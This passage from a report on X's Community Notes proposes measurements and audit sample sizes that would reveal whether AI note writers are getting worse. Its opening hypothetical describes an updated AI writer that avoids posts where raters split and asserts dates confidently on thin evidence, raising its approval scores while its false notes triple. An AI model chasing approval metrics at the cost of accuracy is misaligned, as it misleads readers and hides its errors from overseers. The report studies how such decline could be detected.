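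## Measurements that would show the system getting worse

X judges its AI writers by whether raters approve their notes. The Helpful rate, the hit rate (which sets a writer's quota) and the verdict success rate (which ignores undecided notes) all measure that approval, so all three can rise while the notes get worse. For example, an update could lead an AI writer to avoid posts on which raters tend to split, and to date old photographs confidently even when its evidence is thin.

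| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 100 | 150 |
| Not Helpful | 40 | 10 |
| Undecided | 860 | 840 |
| Helpful rate | 10% | 15% |
| Hit rate | 6% | 14% |
| Verdict success rate | 71% | 94% |
| False notes among the Helpful ones | 3 | 9 |
| Share of displayed notes that are false | 3% | 6% |

Only the last two rows show the problem, and those figures can't be obtained from ratings. X's quota rule would also raise the writer's limit from 22 notes a day to 170. If the writer submitted that many, X would display about 46 of the writer's false notes a month instead of two. Readers would also get many more accurate notes, so the update might still be worth keeping, but nobody could judge that without knowing the error rate.

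A measurement can warn of this kind of decline only if developers aren't already selecting or training their models to do well on it.

### Signals in the public data

X releases notes, ratings and contributor data every day, but note statuses come out with a 48-hour delay, according to Miller and colleagues. The data can still be used to track monthly trends, though the delay is too long for following a rumour on election night.

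Anyone can use these data to count *reversals*, cases in which a note rated Helpful loses that status as more people rate it. A reversal can mean that the first raters trusted a convincing draft and later raters opened the source. If reversals became more common among model-written notes but not among human-written ones, that would be a reason to investigate. In Purnell's data, model-written notes were more stable than human-written ones.

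Counting reversals misses errors that nobody notices, and it can include accurate notes that lost their status, as one did after the Telegram appeal that the Columbia Journalism Review described. A writer can also keep its count low by deleting notes as soon as their ratings turn bad, so analysts should count deletions too. Analysts can also check whether the late ratings arrived in a burst from one side, because the data include the time of each rating and an identifier for the rater.

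Variety is harder to define but also measurable. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a study of the programme's first four years, extracts the links from English notes and comes with a dataset and code that others can reuse. One simple measure is the *effective number of sources*:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each site)

If ten sites each supply 10% of the links, the squared shares sum to 0.10, and the effective number of sites, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 10. If one site supplies 55% and nine others supply 5% each, the sum is 0.325 and the effective number is about 3, although writers still use ten sites. A fall in the effective number would be a sign that one site's mistakes could reach many notes. Analysts could also measure how similar the wording is in notes on unrelated posts, which would detect the bland uniformity that Li and colleagues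 feared.

Neither measure distinguishes harmful uniformity from good practice. For example, when a county explains what happened to its ballot envelopes, every note on the subject should probably cite the county. It is therefore better to compare notes on the same subject over time, looking separately at those written by people and those written by models. A developer could game both measures by adding unnecessary links or by telling the model to vary its phrasing.

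The remaining public signal is how often people propose an alternative to the model's note. In June 2026, people had proposed a note on 58% of the posts that had a Helpful one. If that share kept falling, raters would have fewer chances to compare a model's account of a post with a person's. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* reports a related number, the share of published notes written by AI contributors or by AI and people together. That number counts only published notes, so it can stay the same while human alternatives disappear.

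A human note isn't always independent, because its writer may have read the model's note first or copied an answer from a chatbot. A stricter count would include only human notes that appeared before the model's, or whose writers hadn't rated the model's note. Both checks are possible with the public data, but the data don't show who asked Grok. People could also easily inflate the count with hasty notes that add nothing.

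Outsiders could track how often notes on the same post contradict each other on a date, place or number, and send those cases to an expert. If a person's note dates a video to 2019 and the model's dates it to 2018, at least one is wrong. A rise in contradictions would be a warning even before anyone had worked out which notes were right. But two notes that repeat the same false article will agree, so this measure would miss errors that people and models share.

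### Randomly invited raters

The most active raters don't represent contributors as a whole. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings, and that its members engage selectively and are more politically polarised than other contributors. If a model learns to write notes they like, its Helpful rate could rise while most contributors like its notes less.

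Inviting contributors at random to rate a note would reveal that difference. Suppose 75% of regular raters' ratings on model-written notes are Helpful, compared with 73% of invited raters' ratings. If the first figure rose to 80% over six months while the second fell to 70%, the model would probably be adapting to the regular raters.

X already collects some ratings in a similar way. Its public ratings file, in the format used in 2025, marks whether each rating came from a sample of contributors or by the ordinary route, so outsiders can compare the two. But the file doesn't list people who ignored an invitation. If 1,000 people are invited and 100 respond, the 100 may be mostly the same hyperactive minority. X could publish the response rate and weight the answers so that frequent and occasional raters count in proportion to their share of all contributors.

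For this check, X would have to draw the notes at random as well as the people. Its ordinary rating notifications give priority to notes by top writers, so a comparison based on them would overlook writers with weaker records.

Random invitations are also harder to manipulate than open rating, where a few accounts can sway a note that has few ratings. A campaign would need about 28,000 of the 1.41 million enrolled accounts to make up 2% of the people invited. But honest raters can still believe the same false story as everyone else, or ask the same chatbot about it.

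X could survey ordinary users as well as its contributors. Twitter did this repeatedly before the 2022 release, surveying between 3,000 and more than 19,000 people each time, and reported consistent results through the year as the news changed. Repeating the same survey each quarter with model-written and human-written notes would show whether readers still find both informative. But it would measure helpfulness, and readers are no better placed than raters to spot a false date.

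### Raters who are good at spotting errors

X gives some raters more weight than others, mainly for predicting a note's verdict. To stop raters copying the verdict, it scores them only on ratings made before the note has one. If the note later switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings made before the latest switch count, according to the *Contributor scores* page of the Community Notes guide. Late ratings still affect the note's status.

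This rule prevents copying but doesn't reward accuracy. In the example of the updated AI writer, a rater who correctly objected to all nine false notes would have disagreed with nine Helpful verdicts. A rater's record therefore looks worse the more errors they catch that others miss. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude from research on crowdsourcing that systems should judge participants against targets the participants don't determine themselves.

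X also has a filter aimed more directly at errors. In releases up to 2025, the scoring code can keep a note from becoming Helpful if unusually many raters tick "incorrect". It compares how often raters whose viewpoints are close to the note's slant tick "incorrect" on this note with how often they tick it on other notes. An objection from people who would normally like the note is more informative than one from its opponents, and the comparison gives little influence to a person who calls everything incorrect. But the filter depends on raters noticing the error, and they can also tick "incorrect" because they dislike a true statement.

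A better filter would need notes already known to be accurate or false, such as notes that experts have checked. Suppose one rater objects to 80% of false notes and 10% of accurate ones, so an objection is eight times as likely on a false note. If 3% of notes are false, one objection raises the probability that a note is false from 3% to about 20%, and a second from an equally good, independent rater raises it to about 66%. A rater who objects to 80% of both kinds gives no information about which notes are false, even though they object to most of the false ones.

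Even after one good rater objects, the note is therefore still more likely true than false, so it makes sense to send it for checking rather than hide it. The share of Helpful notes that draw such objections would be a useful monthly measure. But raters may be good at different things, and a good record on vaccine notes is weak evidence that someone can judge old photographs. A patient manipulator could also build a good record on easy notes and then use it against a political target. X would need to keep adding newly checked notes, and outsiders could calculate the scores only if X or the experts published the answers.

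### Planting notes with known errors

X could test raters with planted errors, much as airport security staff are sometimes tested with fake weapons. Researchers would take accurate notes and alter one detail, such as the year of a photograph, or replace a source with a relevant-looking page that doesn't support the claim. They would show raters both altered and unaltered notes and record how many of each would have become Helpful.

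The closest existing work, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulates raters and notes whose quality is known, then measures how often the formula publishes the wrong notes. It finds that the formula suppresses a substantial fraction of helpful notes. Planted notes could measure whether real people are opening fewer sources than they did a year ago, whereas a simulation like this can only test the formula under assumptions about how people rate.

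A test with 200 altered and 200 unaltered notes, at ten ratings each, would take 4,000 ratings, or about 2.5% of the roughly 158,000 ratings a day in Purnell's data. If 30 of the 200 altered notes passed, the estimated pass rate would be 15%, give or take about five percentage points. The unaltered notes are needed because raters who reject everything would catch every error. If half the notes of each kind carried the AI label, X could find out whether raters check labelled notes less carefully.

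The result would depend heavily on which errors the researchers plant. Real errors from a model that has passed several automatic checks may be subtler than an altered date, so a high catch rate would be only partly reassuring. Raters might also learn to recognise the tests, particularly if the alterations followed a pattern. A good design would reuse mistakes that experts found in real model-written notes.

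Volunteers may resent being deceived, and a planted falsehood could spread through screenshots, as the false AI draft about the Boston protest did. X could reduce these risks by asking contributors in advance whether they accept occasional tests, running the tests on old posts, and revealing each one soon afterwards. It would also have to build a tool that shows test notes to raters but not the public, because the test mode in its interface for AI writers hides notes from both. Outsiders could recruit their own participants, but paid participants who know they are in a study may check more carefully than volunteers normally do.

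### How large an expert audit has to be

None of these signals measures the share of displayed notes that are false. To estimate that, experts have to check a random sample of displayed notes without knowing who or what wrote them. They should check separately whether each note is true and whether its source supports it. To track changes over time, they need to repeat the check using the same rules.

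The number of notes depends on the change they want to detect. If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, each period needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change when there is none to 5%, counting both false improvements and false declines. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power). For a rise from 3% to 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0009, or about 745 notes in each period.

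For the cost, suppose two experts check each note and each takes an hour, the time Purnell assumes for writing one.

| Rise in the error rate | Notes per period | Expert hours per period |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 4% | 5,290 | 10,580 |
| 3% to 5% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 3% to 6% | 745 | 1,490 |
| 3% to 9% | 240 | 480 |

At 1,490 hours, a monthly audit would need about nine full-time people. If a check takes half an hour, five would be enough. Purnell's figures imply that volunteers spend about 120,000 hours a month on ratings, so the audit would add only about 1% to the time people spend judging notes, though the experts, unlike the volunteers, would have to be paid.

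A sample as small as the one in the best-known audit is not enough for this purpose. With 205 notes in each period, auditors would have only about a 31% chance of detecting a doubling from 3% to 6%. They could easily find no significant change and wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

Expert mistakes further increase the number of notes needed. The reviewers in that vaccine audit initially agreed on accuracy for 96% of the sampled notes, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The 4% on which they differed is larger than the 3% error rate they were trying to measure. If experts missed 20% of false notes and wrongly failed 2% of accurate ones, a true rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% would look like a rise from 4.3% to 6.7%. Detecting it would take about 1,490 notes per period, twice as many as before. The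 sample might have to be larger still for election rumours, where experts are likely to disagree more.

Auditors would also need 745 notes for each type of writer they want to follow, because averaging model-written notes with human ones could hide a decline in the model-written notes. They could also use the two samples to compare people and models within one period. A quarterly audit of both would take 1,490 notes and about 2,980 expert hours, roughly two-thirds of the time needed to audit one type every month over the same quarter. It would also produce fewer false alarms than monthly testing, though a bad update could run for up to three months before anyone measured its effect.

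Outsiders can draw the sample from X's public data, and they should, so that X can't choose which notes the experts see. They would have to act quickly, because people are more likely to delete a post once it has a note, and an expert can't check whether a correction fits a deleted post. Auditors should also include notes that were displayed and later lost their status, because readers saw those too. A random sample gives a note with a thousand views the same weight as one with ten million, so X could help by releasing view counts, which Miller and colleagues evidently had when they calculated the Community Writer's share of views.

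An audit of displayed notes misses accurate notes that raters kept hidden. Developers could also game the audit if they learned in advance which subjects the experts would cover. Drawing a new random sample from all subjects for each audit makes that difficult.

### Access to data on other platforms

X's openness has already had practical effects. One submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) analyzed X's data and found support for public criticism that notes were slow. It says this criticism led X to announce a new scoring pilot in November 2025. That link is the submission's own interpretation, but nobody could have documented the delay as well without the data. X also invites, in its repository, outside analyses of the scoring output and ideas for alternative algorithms. In a 2024 version, X said it was exploring tools that would let outside programmers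 test how a proposed change affects note quality. Those tools would be most useful if they measured quality by expert verdicts as well as ratings.

Other platforms rely on similar scoring with less outside scrutiny. TikTok, which also adopted X's core algorithm, reported more than 80,000 contributors to Footnotes by July 2025, but that count doesn't measure the notes' accuracy. Outsiders could collect the notes that readers see and have experts check them. To study reversals, rejected notes or biased rating, they would need the individual ratings and each note's history.

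Even if Meta publishes the data it has promised, it would be harder to audit notes there by whether a person or an AI wrote them. Meta treats a person as the author of every note, so unless it also records the use of AI, auditors can't tell notes that people researched themselves from notes they pasted from an AI.

Access matters most before a platform replaces its existing checks. In September 2026 Meta was beginning to test notes in 16 Latin American countries. It plans to consider publishing them there, and moving away from professional fact-checkers, once it is "confident the product is working well". Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organisation that opposes ending Meta's fact-checking programme, wants pilots before any further rollout. A pilot could provide the baseline for a later audit if Meta had experts check 745 notes before the change and published the results. If Meta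 waits until the fact-checkers have gone, fewer people will be available to check notes, and nobody will know the earlier error rate.
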